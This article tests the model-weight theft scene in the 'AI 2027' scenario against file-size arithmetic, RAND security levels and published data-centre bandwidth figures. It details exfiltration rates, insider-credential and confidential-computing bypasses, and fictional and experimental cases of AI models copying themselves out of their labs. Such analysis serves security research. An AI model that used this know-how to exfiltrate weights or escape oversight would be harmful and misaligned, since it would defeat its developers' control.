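# Could frontier AI model weights be stolen within hours? The scenario scenes tested against technical limits

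## The theft scenes and the terms needed to check them

Model-weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an artificial neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the chain multiplies and adds. They start out random, and training adjusts them step by step, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, stored as a very large file.

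The plots of several published scenarios about advanced AI depend on the theft of such a file. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, Chinese intelligence steals a multi-terabyte file of weights from an American laboratory in under two hours. The scene is unusual in giving a file size, a number of servers, transfer rates and a total time, so it can be checked against arithmetic, published engineering and the record of real thefts.

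### Why a copy is enough

A thief who has a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on the subject, lists only two further requirements, which are computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the network's layers fit together. RAND does not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief might even infer it from the structure of the weights.

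Stealing a model also spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those figures are old, and a state that wants to run thousands of copies day and night needs data centres. The thief can also run the copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot get the file back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

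Size is the one property of model weights that helps the defender. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that ideas about how to build a model can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights consist of trillions of numbers, too many to leak that way. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the *AI 2027* supplement on theft and hacking, says that stealing algorithmic secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. But Dean's figures, 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion.

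### Bits, bytes and seconds

Two formulas do most of the work:

- file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
- transfer time = file size ÷ transfer rate

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes. A model's precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. At 16 bits (half precision), a model with one trillion parameters fills 2 TB. At 8 bits it fills 1 TB, and at 4 bits it fills 0.5 TB, usually with some loss of quality.

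Storage engineers count in bytes and network engineers count in bits, and confusing the two makes an answer wrong by a factor of eight. One gigabyte per second (GB/s) equals 8 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). A 100 GB file takes 100 seconds to move at 1 GB/s, but 800 seconds, or more than thirteen minutes, at 1 Gbit/s.

In security, exfiltration means moving data out of its owner's systems without permission. Egress means data leaving a data centre for any reason, and egress bandwidth is the rate at which it can leave.

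### The theft of Agent-2

The laboratory in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever American firm is ahead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps for its own use, mostly for AI research. Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. This speedup makes it worth stealing, because a rival that ran the model would get faster research as well as a better chatbot.

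The AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese intelligence compromised OpenBrain in various ways years ago and has been stealing algorithmic secrets and occasionally code. In mid-2026 the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal the weights. They expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so the Chinese leadership decides to wait for a better model rather than steal Agent-1 now. By early 2027 about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, and the project contains several spies, many of them coerced, for instance through family in China.

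Dean estimates that about 0.5 per cent of the employees with privileged access are compromised at the start, which Dean takes to be roughly the rate of spies on the Manhattan Project, and 1 per cent at the peak in 2026. With about 2,000 such employees, the peak would be some twenty people. But the estimate concerns access to research secrets. The theft requires somebody with administrator rights over the machines that run Agent-2, and presumably fewer employees have those rights.

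The theft happens in February 2027. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials, and the scenario doesn't specify whether this person is friendly, coerced or unwitting. The credentials give access to 25 Nvidia GB300 NVL72 inference servers, which hold the weights and produce the model's answers. Future Timeline (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72 as a rack-scale system that joins dozens of AI chips through fast internal links. Since the servers all run copies of the same model, the attackers can take a different 4 per cent from each. Each fragment is 100 GB, and the 25 together make a file of about 2.5 TB. The scenario equates this with five trillion half-precision parameters, though these would fill 10 TB.

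OpenBrain has protected the servers with a strengthened version of Nvidia's confidential computing, hardware features that encrypt and isolate a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. This protection fails in the scene because the insider's access rights extend into the protected area, where the attackers obtain the key. Decrypting the fragments on the servers might raise an alarm, so the attackers send them out still encrypted and take the key as well.

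The data centre as a whole can send out about 100 GB/s, or 800 Gbit/s. The attackers hold each server below 1 GB/s to avoid a conspicuous traffic spike, and each fragment leaves in less than five minutes, which implies at least a third of a gigabyte per second. Live monitoring is either fooled or switched off. The fragments then travel to China by several parallel routes, through relays that disguise their destination, and the attackers decrypt them there. The active phase, from the first compromised server to the last byte out, takes under two hours.

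The scenario does not specify how much of the two hours is spent copying. If all 25 servers send at once, copying takes five minutes and the rest of the time goes to breaking in and setting up. If they send one after another at five minutes each, copying alone takes 125 minutes, slightly too long. The scenario's phrase "multiple coordinated weights transfers" suggests considerable overlap. The two hours exclude both the years of infiltration and the work of getting the model to run in China, where DeepCent is still scrambling to use Agent-2 efficiently after the theft.

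A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an anomalous transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. The theft can still succeed if the alarm comes too late, because AI 2027 describes the operation as a series of smash-and-grab thefts that are fast but not covert. The scenario and its supplement differ slightly on when the government learns of the theft. In the scenario, the news goes straight to the White House, while in the supplement Dean expects the US government to find out "within a month".

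### What the authors claim for it

The passage on the operation begins "We imagine the theft of the weights as", while the sentence before it, on the years of infiltration, uses "we think". The difference seems deliberate. The claim for the scenario as a whole is stronger still. The summary on its website, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the authors' "best guess", informed by trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. The authors also call their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the theft is set just after that. Dean's numbers rest partly on anonymous polls of security professionals. Dean describes many of the numbers as highly uncertain and invites disagreement.

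The forecast is that a determined state could steal the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, and the scene illustrates it with a theft that takes a morning. The forecast could be right even if the timing is wrong. Dean's own measure of weight security is whether a lab can hold off, with 95 per cent probability, an attacker trying to steal the weights in under two months. A theft spread over six weeks would support the forecast just as well as one finished in a morning, but the scene would be very different, because somebody might notice during those six weeks.

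### How well protected the lab is

By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, the middle of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study. RAND defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The budgets and team sizes below come from Dean, who restates RAND's definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000, several days |
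| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

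RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, but only that one could "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, and it was still being developed in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published that month, is a first draft of requirements meant to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. The scale distills expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about its lower half. Their views on the upper half ranged from SL3 measures being enough against all attackers to no system being able to seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

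OpenBrain's loss is unsurprising given its SL3 grade. China's leaders have made Agent-2 a priority, and stopping an operation of that kind is the purpose of SL5, two levels higher. But we can't infer from the grade how fast the lab would lose. SL3 is meant to deal with insiders, and RAND's measures for it include automated anomaly detection and requiring authorised users to work through a software interface that makes illegitimate copying harder. The scene therefore depends on an insider who, with a state's help, can get past protections designed with insiders in mind.

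OpenBrain's defences also mix security levels. It has confidential computing, which RAND lists under SL4. It evidently lacks another SL4 measure, hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, since it closes most of its outside connections only after the theft. The scenario rates OpenBrain at SL3, and by RAND's list a lab at that level may well lack such limits. But Dean calls restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching SL3, so by that account OpenBrain should have gone some way towards limiting them. With an open exit of 100 GB/s, it has not done much, and the theft as described does not fit the SL3 rating.

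### Scenes in which the AI copies itself out

In other stories, the model steals its own weights. Dean calls this self-exfiltration, meaning that an AI copies itself to any storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The physical problem is the same because the same number of bytes has to leave those buildings.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern based on the machine learning of about 2022, comes closest to providing a second set of figures. An experimental AI at a company named "MoogleBook" breaks into a badly written website in the small hours, while the researcher in charge is asleep, and copies its weights to the website's server. The file is 50 TB, twenty times the size of Agent-2. The tripwires meant to catch exfiltration do not go off, and Gwern jokes that MoogleBook's staff "have forgotten how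 to count that low". Gwern gives no transfer rate, but the episode appears under the heading "1 Day", and copying 50 TB in 24 hours takes an average of about 0.6 GB/s. Finishing in five hours, before the researcher got up, would take 2.8 GB/s, or 22 Gbit/s, into a single rented cloud machine, nearly three times the most that any one server sends in the Agent-2 theft. Like *AI 2027*, the story assumes that a transfer of this size can pass for ordinary traffic at a big enough company.

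In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Clymer, the model leaves its laboratory with a human courier instead of over a network. The model, U3, already controls the laboratory's data centres and has been running its security. It gives "a compressed version of itself" to an informant inside the company who works for Israeli intelligence, and "within months" it is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia. Clymer gives no file size, transfer rate or number of hours. Compression and a courier would ease two of the hardest constraints, the size of the file and the speed of the exit, but the story does not say how far the model shrank or what the informant carried it on. Clymer calls the story "not a prediction" but finds it "disturbingly plausible". Its resemblance to *AI 2027* should not count as independent support, because Clymer thanks Kokotajlo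 and Thomas Larsen for conversations that inspired it.

The AI Futures Project left an escape out of its main story. Its writers think that for Agent-4, a later and hostile model, the risk of detection would outweigh the benefit of escaping, though they say they could be wrong. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, by another writer, instead has self-replicating AIs spreading from mid-2026. A companion piece, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, places Agent-4's escape in October 2027. The idea has some experimental support. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* covers a Palisade Research test in which AI models copied themselves to other machines, and quotes experts who considered the test environments too easy a target.

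The Agent-2 scene is the one to test because only it includes a number of machines and a rate for each. Gwern gives a size and a rough time, and Clymer gives neither.

### The links in the chain

The Agent-2 theft works only if every one of these questions has an answer that suits the thief:

- How many bytes do the weights of a frontier model really fill, at the precision in which the inference servers hold them?
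- Can a file of that size get out of a data centre in minutes or hours, and would it stand out against the normal outgoing traffic?
- Do one employee's administrator credentials open 25 servers, the weights in their memory and the key, in spite of confidential computing?
- If an alarm goes off, can anyone understand it and cut the connection before the last fragment has left?
- Would an enforced cap on outgoing data turn hours into months, and do copies of the weights exist in places that the cap does not cover?
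- Once the file has arrived, how long does it take to get the model running on the thief's own hardware, and running well enough to matter?

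## How large the stolen file would be

The AI Futures Project's figures for the stolen file, five trillion half-precision parameters in about 2.5 TB, don't fit together. By the formula for file size, five trillion parameters fill:

- 10 TB at 16 bits
- 5 TB at 8 bits
- 2.5 TB at 4 bits

The scene's 2.5 TB figure is right only if "half-precision" means 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. The term may refer to half of 8 bits, the standard in the forecast table behind the scenario, but nothing in the scene confirms this. At 16 bits, a 2.5 TB file would hold only 1.25 trillion parameters, fewer than some models that anyone could download in 2026.

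That forecast table implies an even larger file. Dean puts the weights of a frontier model, at 8 bits, at 4 TB in December 2025, 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027. At 8 bits per parameter, the file size in terabytes equals the parameter count in trillions. A straight line between the last two dates gives about nine trillion parameters in February 2027, the month of the theft. A model that size would take up 4.5 TB at 4 bits, 9 TB at 8 and 18 TB at 16. The slip over half precision therefore explains only part of the gap, because the model sizes in the table and the scene also differ.

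Model size peaks in April 2027 in Dean's table. Dean expects models to grow until then roughly as they have in the past, and then to shrink to 8 TB in August and 5 TB in December, as automated research makes it possible to get the same ability from fewer parameters. Because the Chinese leadership in the story waits for a better model, the file it has to move is nearly as large as it could have been.

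The discrepancy mostly reduces the thieves' spare time. If 10 TB is split among 25 servers, each holds 400 GB instead of 100 GB, and sending a fragment at the scene's rate takes up to twenty minutes instead of five. The transfer still fits into two hours if all the servers send at once, but takes more than eight hours if they send one after another.

### Open models in 2026

Open-weight models help show which figure is more realistic, because anyone can download their weights and check the size. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the largest of these models when it came out in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download.

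hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) lists the model's weights as 4-bit, for which the formula predicts a file of 1.4 TB. The real file is 11 per cent larger, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Some excess is normal, because 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and developers tend to keep the more sensitive parts of a network at higher precision. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, a model with five trillion parameters would take up 2.8 TB.

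V4 Pro, the largest model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek's model card. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains that the download mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The dimensions listed there imply that about 97 per cent of the parameters are 4-bit, so the file should be a little over 0.8 TB. DeepSeek released an updated version in August 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) released its own 4-bit edition of that version two weeks later.

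Model sizes are rising quickly. AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* names V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, as the biggest Chinese models before Kimi K3, both with 1.6 trillion parameters. V4 Pro had appeared only three months before Kimi K3. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The file in the Agent-2 scene is 60 per cent larger than Kimi K3's, a modest increase for a leading American laboratory's best model half a year later.

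### Why the thief needs all of it

Kimi K3 and V4 Pro are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16. Only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4 per cent, are used to produce each token. In V4 Pro, the router selects 6 of 384 experts, and 49 billion parameters are used, about 3 per cent of the total.

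A thief who left some experts behind would get a model with gaps, because the few per cent of parameters in use change with each token. Every layer selects its own experts for each token, so a page or two of varied text will use a large share of them. Knowledge is also spread across the experts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examined how well 41 mixture-of-experts models recall obscure facts. The total number of parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in their scores, and the number active per token for only 41 per cent.

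This design makes the theft harder because the file is many times larger than one would expect from the running cost per token. Once the thief has the file, they can run the model at the same low cost per token as the owner, but the whole file still has to fit in the memory of their machines.

### What outsiders know about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. One way to estimate them is from price and speed, since smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses this method to estimate around 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a possible error of a factor of two, and around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. At 8 bits per parameter, they would fill 0.2 and 0.4 TB, which would make a theft scene much easier to write plausibly.

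Li instead estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. The year a minor museum was founded can't be deduced, so a model has to have stored it, and storage takes parameters. Li put about 1,400 questions of rising obscurity to 93 open models of known size and found that every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Applying this relationship in reverse gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. The estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

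Those ranges are wide because small changes to the method can shift the estimates a lot. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. The rounding raised small models' scores and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. About 9 per cent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though the two researchers don't trust that figure either. Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the whole study in about four days, and that "no single point estimate is honest". The current version gives ranges.

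Declining to answer can also lower a model's score, and with it the estimate of its size. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the figure for the older Opus 4.5. Li doesn't believe the model shrank. Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often when it is unsure, and a refusal earns no points.

A disclosure recorded in Thompson's running table of model sizes provides one good check on these estimates. In November 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of xAI, said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 had 6 trillion. Li's estimate for Grok-4 is 2.0 trillion, a third too low, but the range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion contains the disclosed number.

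| Model | Parameters (trillions) | TB at 8 bits | TB at 4 bits | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Published weights |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Published weights |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 (real file: 1.56) | Published weights |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Chief executive's statement |
| Grok-5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Chief executive's statement |
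| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11.2 | 1.1–11.2 | 0.6–5.6 | Estimate from test scores |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15.1 | 1.5–15.1 | 0.8–7.6 | Estimate from test scores |
| Agent-2, in the scene | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Fiction |
| Frontier model of February 2027, in the supplement | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | Forecast, interpolated |

Five trillion parameters is a sensible guess for a leading model of early 2027, since it lies between the two sizes Musk disclosed and close to the middle estimate for GPT-5.5. Nine trillion is also possible. We can't tell from the public evidence which is closer, especially as Li's list stops around the middle of 2026.

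### Which precision the servers would hold

The evidence on the number of bits per weight is better, and it supports the smaller file size. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both distribute their largest models mostly at 4 bits, and the chips in the scene's GB300 servers can calculate directly in 4-bit formats. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of a model has good reason to use these formats, because smaller weights leave more memory for users' requests and take less time to read. So 2.5 TB is a believable size for the copy of Agent-2 on its inference servers, and the mistake is probably in the label.

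The thieves take the weights from the inference servers, which hold a compact version. OpenBrain never quite finishes training Agent-2 and updates the weights every day, and the training machines would normally keep them at a higher precision. A thief who broke in there would have to copy 10 TB or more. Thieves who only want to run the model lose little by taking the compact version, since OpenBrain's own researchers use the same one, but it is a somewhat worse starting point for further training.

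### What goes with the weights, and what can stay

To run the weights, the thief also needs:

- the configuration, which records how many layers and experts the network has, how wide they are and how the router chooses
- the tokenizer, the table that turns text into the numbered tokens the model works with, and back again
- the inference code, the software that carries out the calculations in the right order

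V4 Pro shows how specific these can be. SemiAnalysis lists 61 layers, 128 attention heads, a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and two kinds of attention (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones), which alternate through most of the layers. With the wrong tokenizer, a perfect copy of the weights produces gibberish. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI published a detailed technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software with Kimi K3's weights. The company evidently thought that outsiders would need some help with the model, and the thief of a secret model would not get such help.

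A configuration file takes up kilobytes and a tokenizer megabytes, and even a bulky software package is tiny next to 2.5 TB. An inference server needs all three to work, so the attackers in the scene are already on machines that hold them. The scene mentions only the weights and the key, but leaving out the other files doesn't make it less plausible.

The thief can leave behind the training data and the optimizer state, which is often larger than the weights. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, keeps running averages of its past adjustments. Adam, for years the most common optimizer, keeps two such numbers for every parameter. At the usual 32 bits per number, that comes to 40 TB for five trillion parameters. Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, needs about half as much. A model doesn't use the optimizer state to answer questions, and a thief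 who wants to train the model further can restart the averages from zero.

### Shrinking the file first

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking weights far beyond the usual two- to fourfold reduction. However, the results come mainly from models of up to seven billion parameters, about 700 times smaller than Agent-2, and the compressed weights needed repair training afterwards.

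Even if the result holds for the largest models, it doesn't suit this theft, because someone would have to shrink the file on computers in OpenBrain's data centre before sending it out. They would have to process trillions of numbers on servers that are busy answering the company's researchers, or move the weights to other machines first. Either would use up some of the two hours and give the defenders an unexplained workload to notice in addition to the transfer.

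Encryption is also an obstacle to compression. The fragments in the scene are still encrypted when they leave the servers, and well-encrypted data doesn't compress because it looks like random noise. To shrink the weights, the thieves would have to decrypt them on site and risk the alarm that the plan avoids, all to save a few minutes of copying. Compression would be much more worthwhile if a cap on outgoing data slowed the transfer and the thieves had weeks to complete it.

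## How fast the data could leave the data centre

If the attackers could use all of the data centre's 100 GB/s outbound bandwidth, they could copy out Agent-2's 2.5 TB of weights in 25 seconds. The limit of 1 GB/s per server makes the transfer slower, and how inconspicuous it makes the attackers depends on how many of the 25 servers send at the same time.

| Schedule | Total rate | Share of the exit | Time for 2.5 TB | Time for 10 TB |
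|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole exit | 100 GB/s | 100% | 25 s | 100 s |
| All 25 servers at once, 1 GB/s each | 25 GB/s | 25% | 100 s | 6 min 40 s |
| All 25 servers at once, a third of a GB/s each | 8.3 GB/s | 8% | 5 min | 20 min |
| One server after another, 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 1% | 42 min | 2 h 47 min |

If all 25 servers send at 1 GB/s, the theft uses a quarter of the data centre's outbound bandwidth, which is conspicuous. Slowing each server so that its fragment takes five minutes to send reduces this to 8 per cent. The least conspicuous plan in the table has the servers take turns, which uses 1 per cent. Copying then takes 42 minutes, leaving more than an hour of the two-hour limit for breaking in. A 10 TB file would exceed the limit on that plan unless at least two servers sent at once.

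Copying 2.5 TB in two hours takes an average of 2.8 Gbit/s, well under 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s), while 10 TB takes about 11 Gbit/s. If breaking in took ninety minutes and left thirty for copying, the rates would rise to 11 and 44 Gbit/s. A stage of the route would slow the theft only if it couldn't carry data at the required rate.

### From the chips to the exit

Each of the 25 servers is a rack of 18 trays, with four AI chips in each tray. According to NVIDIA's specification, the rack's 72 chips have 20 TB of memory and can read it at up to 576 TB/s. At that speed, reading 2.5 TB takes about four thousandths of a second. If one copy of the weights is spread evenly across the 72 chips, about three chips hold a 4 per cent fragment, so it could come from a single tray.

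The weights may also be on the tray's drives. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four solid-state drives per tray, which typically serve as a fast local cache. In the previous generation, the GB200, each drive holds 3.84 TB, according to the copy of NVIDIA's guide on Manuals.plus. One drive of that size could hold the whole 2.5 TB file. Server drives read several gigabytes a second, much slower than the chips' memory but faster than the attackers want to send the data.

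Software is a more likely cause of delay at this stage. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moves model weights between machines. In its tests, a 40 GB transfer between two eight-chip machines took about 0.2 seconds when one machine read directly from the other's chip memory, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The same transfer took 32 seconds with the object store of Ray, a common open-source system for spreading work over many machines, because the object store first copies the data into ordinary memory and repackages it. Even the slower transfer ran at 1.25 GB/s, slightly above the limit that the attackers set themselves.

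The next stage is the network card, and here it matters which network the card belongs to. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* lists four separate networks:

- NVLink, which joins the chips within a rack
- the cluster network, which joins the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job
- the front-end network, which leads to storage and the rest of the data centre
- the management network, for configuring the machines

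Data leaves through the front-end network, which is much slower than the links inside a rack or the cluster network. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, estimates that the links inside a rack have about 504 times the bandwidth of traditional connections between data centres, the cluster network 56 times and the front-end network 7 times.

NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a GB300 design in which each tray has four 800 Gbit/s cards for the cluster network and one card with two 400 Gbit/s ports for the front end. In NVIDIA's own DGX version of the rack, the front-end ports run at 200 Gbit/s. One such port carries 25 GB/s and could send the entire 2.5 TB file in 100 seconds, so the attackers don't need 25 servers for speed. Splitting the file keeps the traffic from each server low, but it requires compromising 24 more servers.

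A load like this would barely affect the internal switches. NVIDIA's design uses front-end switches with 128 ports of 400 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s per switch (a terabit, Tbit, is a thousand gigabits). If all 25 servers each sent data at 1 GB/s, they would use 0.4 per cent of one switch's capacity.

A firewall, which inspects traffic between the internal network and the outside, is more likely than a switch to slow the transfer because it does more work on each packet, the small chunk in which data travels. Companies sometimes route bulk transfers around firewalls for that reason. But large data-centre firewalls handle 100 Gbit/s or more, many times the 2.8 Gbit/s that a two-hour theft needs. A firewall that blocks unknown destinations stops the transfer at any speed, but that is a security rule rather than a limit on hardware capacity.

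### How wide the exit is

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 make the scene's 800 Gbit/s look small for a connection between two large AI data centres:

- The Korean telecoms company KT sells exactly 800 Gbit/s as a single dedicated line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects*.
- Google sells private connections to its cloud in steps of 3.2 Tbit/s. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks for the AI era*, calculate that one such step moves a petabyte (1,000 TB) in 0.7 hours. It would move 2.5 TB in about six seconds.
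- Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) gives 51.2 Tbit/s for a single pair of optical fibres, 64 times the scene's exit. The connection between just two of its AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone that the company spent ten years building.
- Microsoft planned a network of over 300 Tbit/s between its main AI regions, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*.

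Cisco estimates that joining two AI sites into one training cluster takes 12,000 to 32,000 ports, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for ordinary traffic between them. The outbound connection in the scene is equivalent to one port on current 800 Gbit/s equipment.

Most of this capacity is little use to a thief because it leads to another of the company's own buildings. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that links its new AI data centres directly to each other. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* also describes it as a separate optical network for AI work. Meta runs two backbones, one between its data centres and another from the data centres to the points where it connects with outside carriers. Thieves would have to send the file out through a connection to outside carriers or over a private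 line to a partner.

Companies say much less about how much a single site can send to the public internet, but Google's cloud limits give some idea of the scale. *Announcing higher VM-to-internet throughput for several Compute Engine families* (Kelkar, 2023) gives a limit of 7 Gbit/s for one rented machine sending to the internet, or 25 Gbit/s for customers who turn on a faster service. The scene's limit of 8 Gbit/s per server is close to the lower of these limits, and thirty-two machines sending at the higher one would fill the scene's exit. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* also lists a quota on the total that each customer's machines in a region can send out, so a laboratory that rents its computers may be able to send less than the building's connection can carry.

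For a large site, 100 GB/s to the outside is a reasonable guess, but the theft doesn't depend on it. If the capacity were 100 gigabits per second instead of 100 gigabytes, the file could still leave in 200 seconds. The plan with five minutes per fragment would use two-thirds of the outgoing bandwidth instead of 8 per cent, and the plan with 25 servers at 1 GB/s would exceed it. Sending the fragments one after another would still take 42 minutes and use 8 per cent.

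### Why laboratories move weights all the time

Data centres have connections this large because they move training data, saved copies of partly trained models and, increasingly, the weights themselves. Users' conversations alone wouldn't require this much capacity. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a million simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second come to 0.2 GB/s, although the extra data sent with each token can multiply that many times.

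Much of the traffic in weights comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to the scores. Usually one group of chips generates the attempts and another adjusts the weights. After each round, the first group must receive the new weights before it can continue. Ye and colleagues put the usual interval between these transfers at a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. Because idle chips are expensive, engineers have worked hard to move very large models quickly.

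The fastest published result for a model of this size comes from *fabric-lib* (2025), by Licker, Hu and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity. They moved the trillion parameters of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model, from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 1.2 seconds. The inference chips stored the weights at 8 bits, so about 1 TB arrived, at an average of more than 800 GB/s. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. ByteDance's system delivered about 1 TB of dummy weights in 3.1 seconds in a test with 1,024 chips. Slower methods are still in use, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports almost a minute for a full broadcast of Kimi K2.

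In many of these transfers, sending the data over the network takes less time than preparing and loading it. The training system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends out about 260 GB of weights after every step. The data alone would reach each receiving machine in around 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software has to gather the weights from many chips, convert them and load them at the other end. A thief who copies encrypted fragments as they are can leave the converting and loading until after the transfer.

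All of these records come from networks inside a data centre, which a thief can't use to get the file out. Ye and colleagues also measured a transfer between two data centres, which is a better guide to the Agent-2 theft. The data went through each machine's single 200 Gbit/s front-end card, using TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The first copy of a small, nine-billion-parameter model, about 20 GB, arrived in 2.5 seconds. That is 8 GB/s, about a third of the card's rated speed but eight times what one server sends in the scene.

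Over longer distances, engineers avoid sending the whole model. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, trained its trillion-parameter model Composer 2 in one place while partner clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training cluster uploaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes, to shared cloud storage after every step. Each upload still used all of the cluster's outgoing bandwidth.

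The partner was Fireworks AI, which rents out inference servers. Its *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives 1.1 TB for a full copy of the weights in its sample run and an average of 22 GB for the changes between versions. A new version reaches clusters around the world within a few minutes. Full copies are still sent from time to time so that errors in the chain of changes can't build up. In an illustration on Fireworks AI's site, this happens every 25 steps, and a full copy reaches Ohio, Virginia and Frankfurt in about 50 seconds. That time, which is illustrative and not measured, implies 22 GB/s to each site, a speed the links above could carry.

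Companies that train across several sites routinely send a terabyte of weights out of a building within minutes, so the speed of the theft is believable. This traffic gives the thieves only limited cover, because the legitimate copies go to a few known destinations and most are one-fiftieth the size of the full model.

### The route to China

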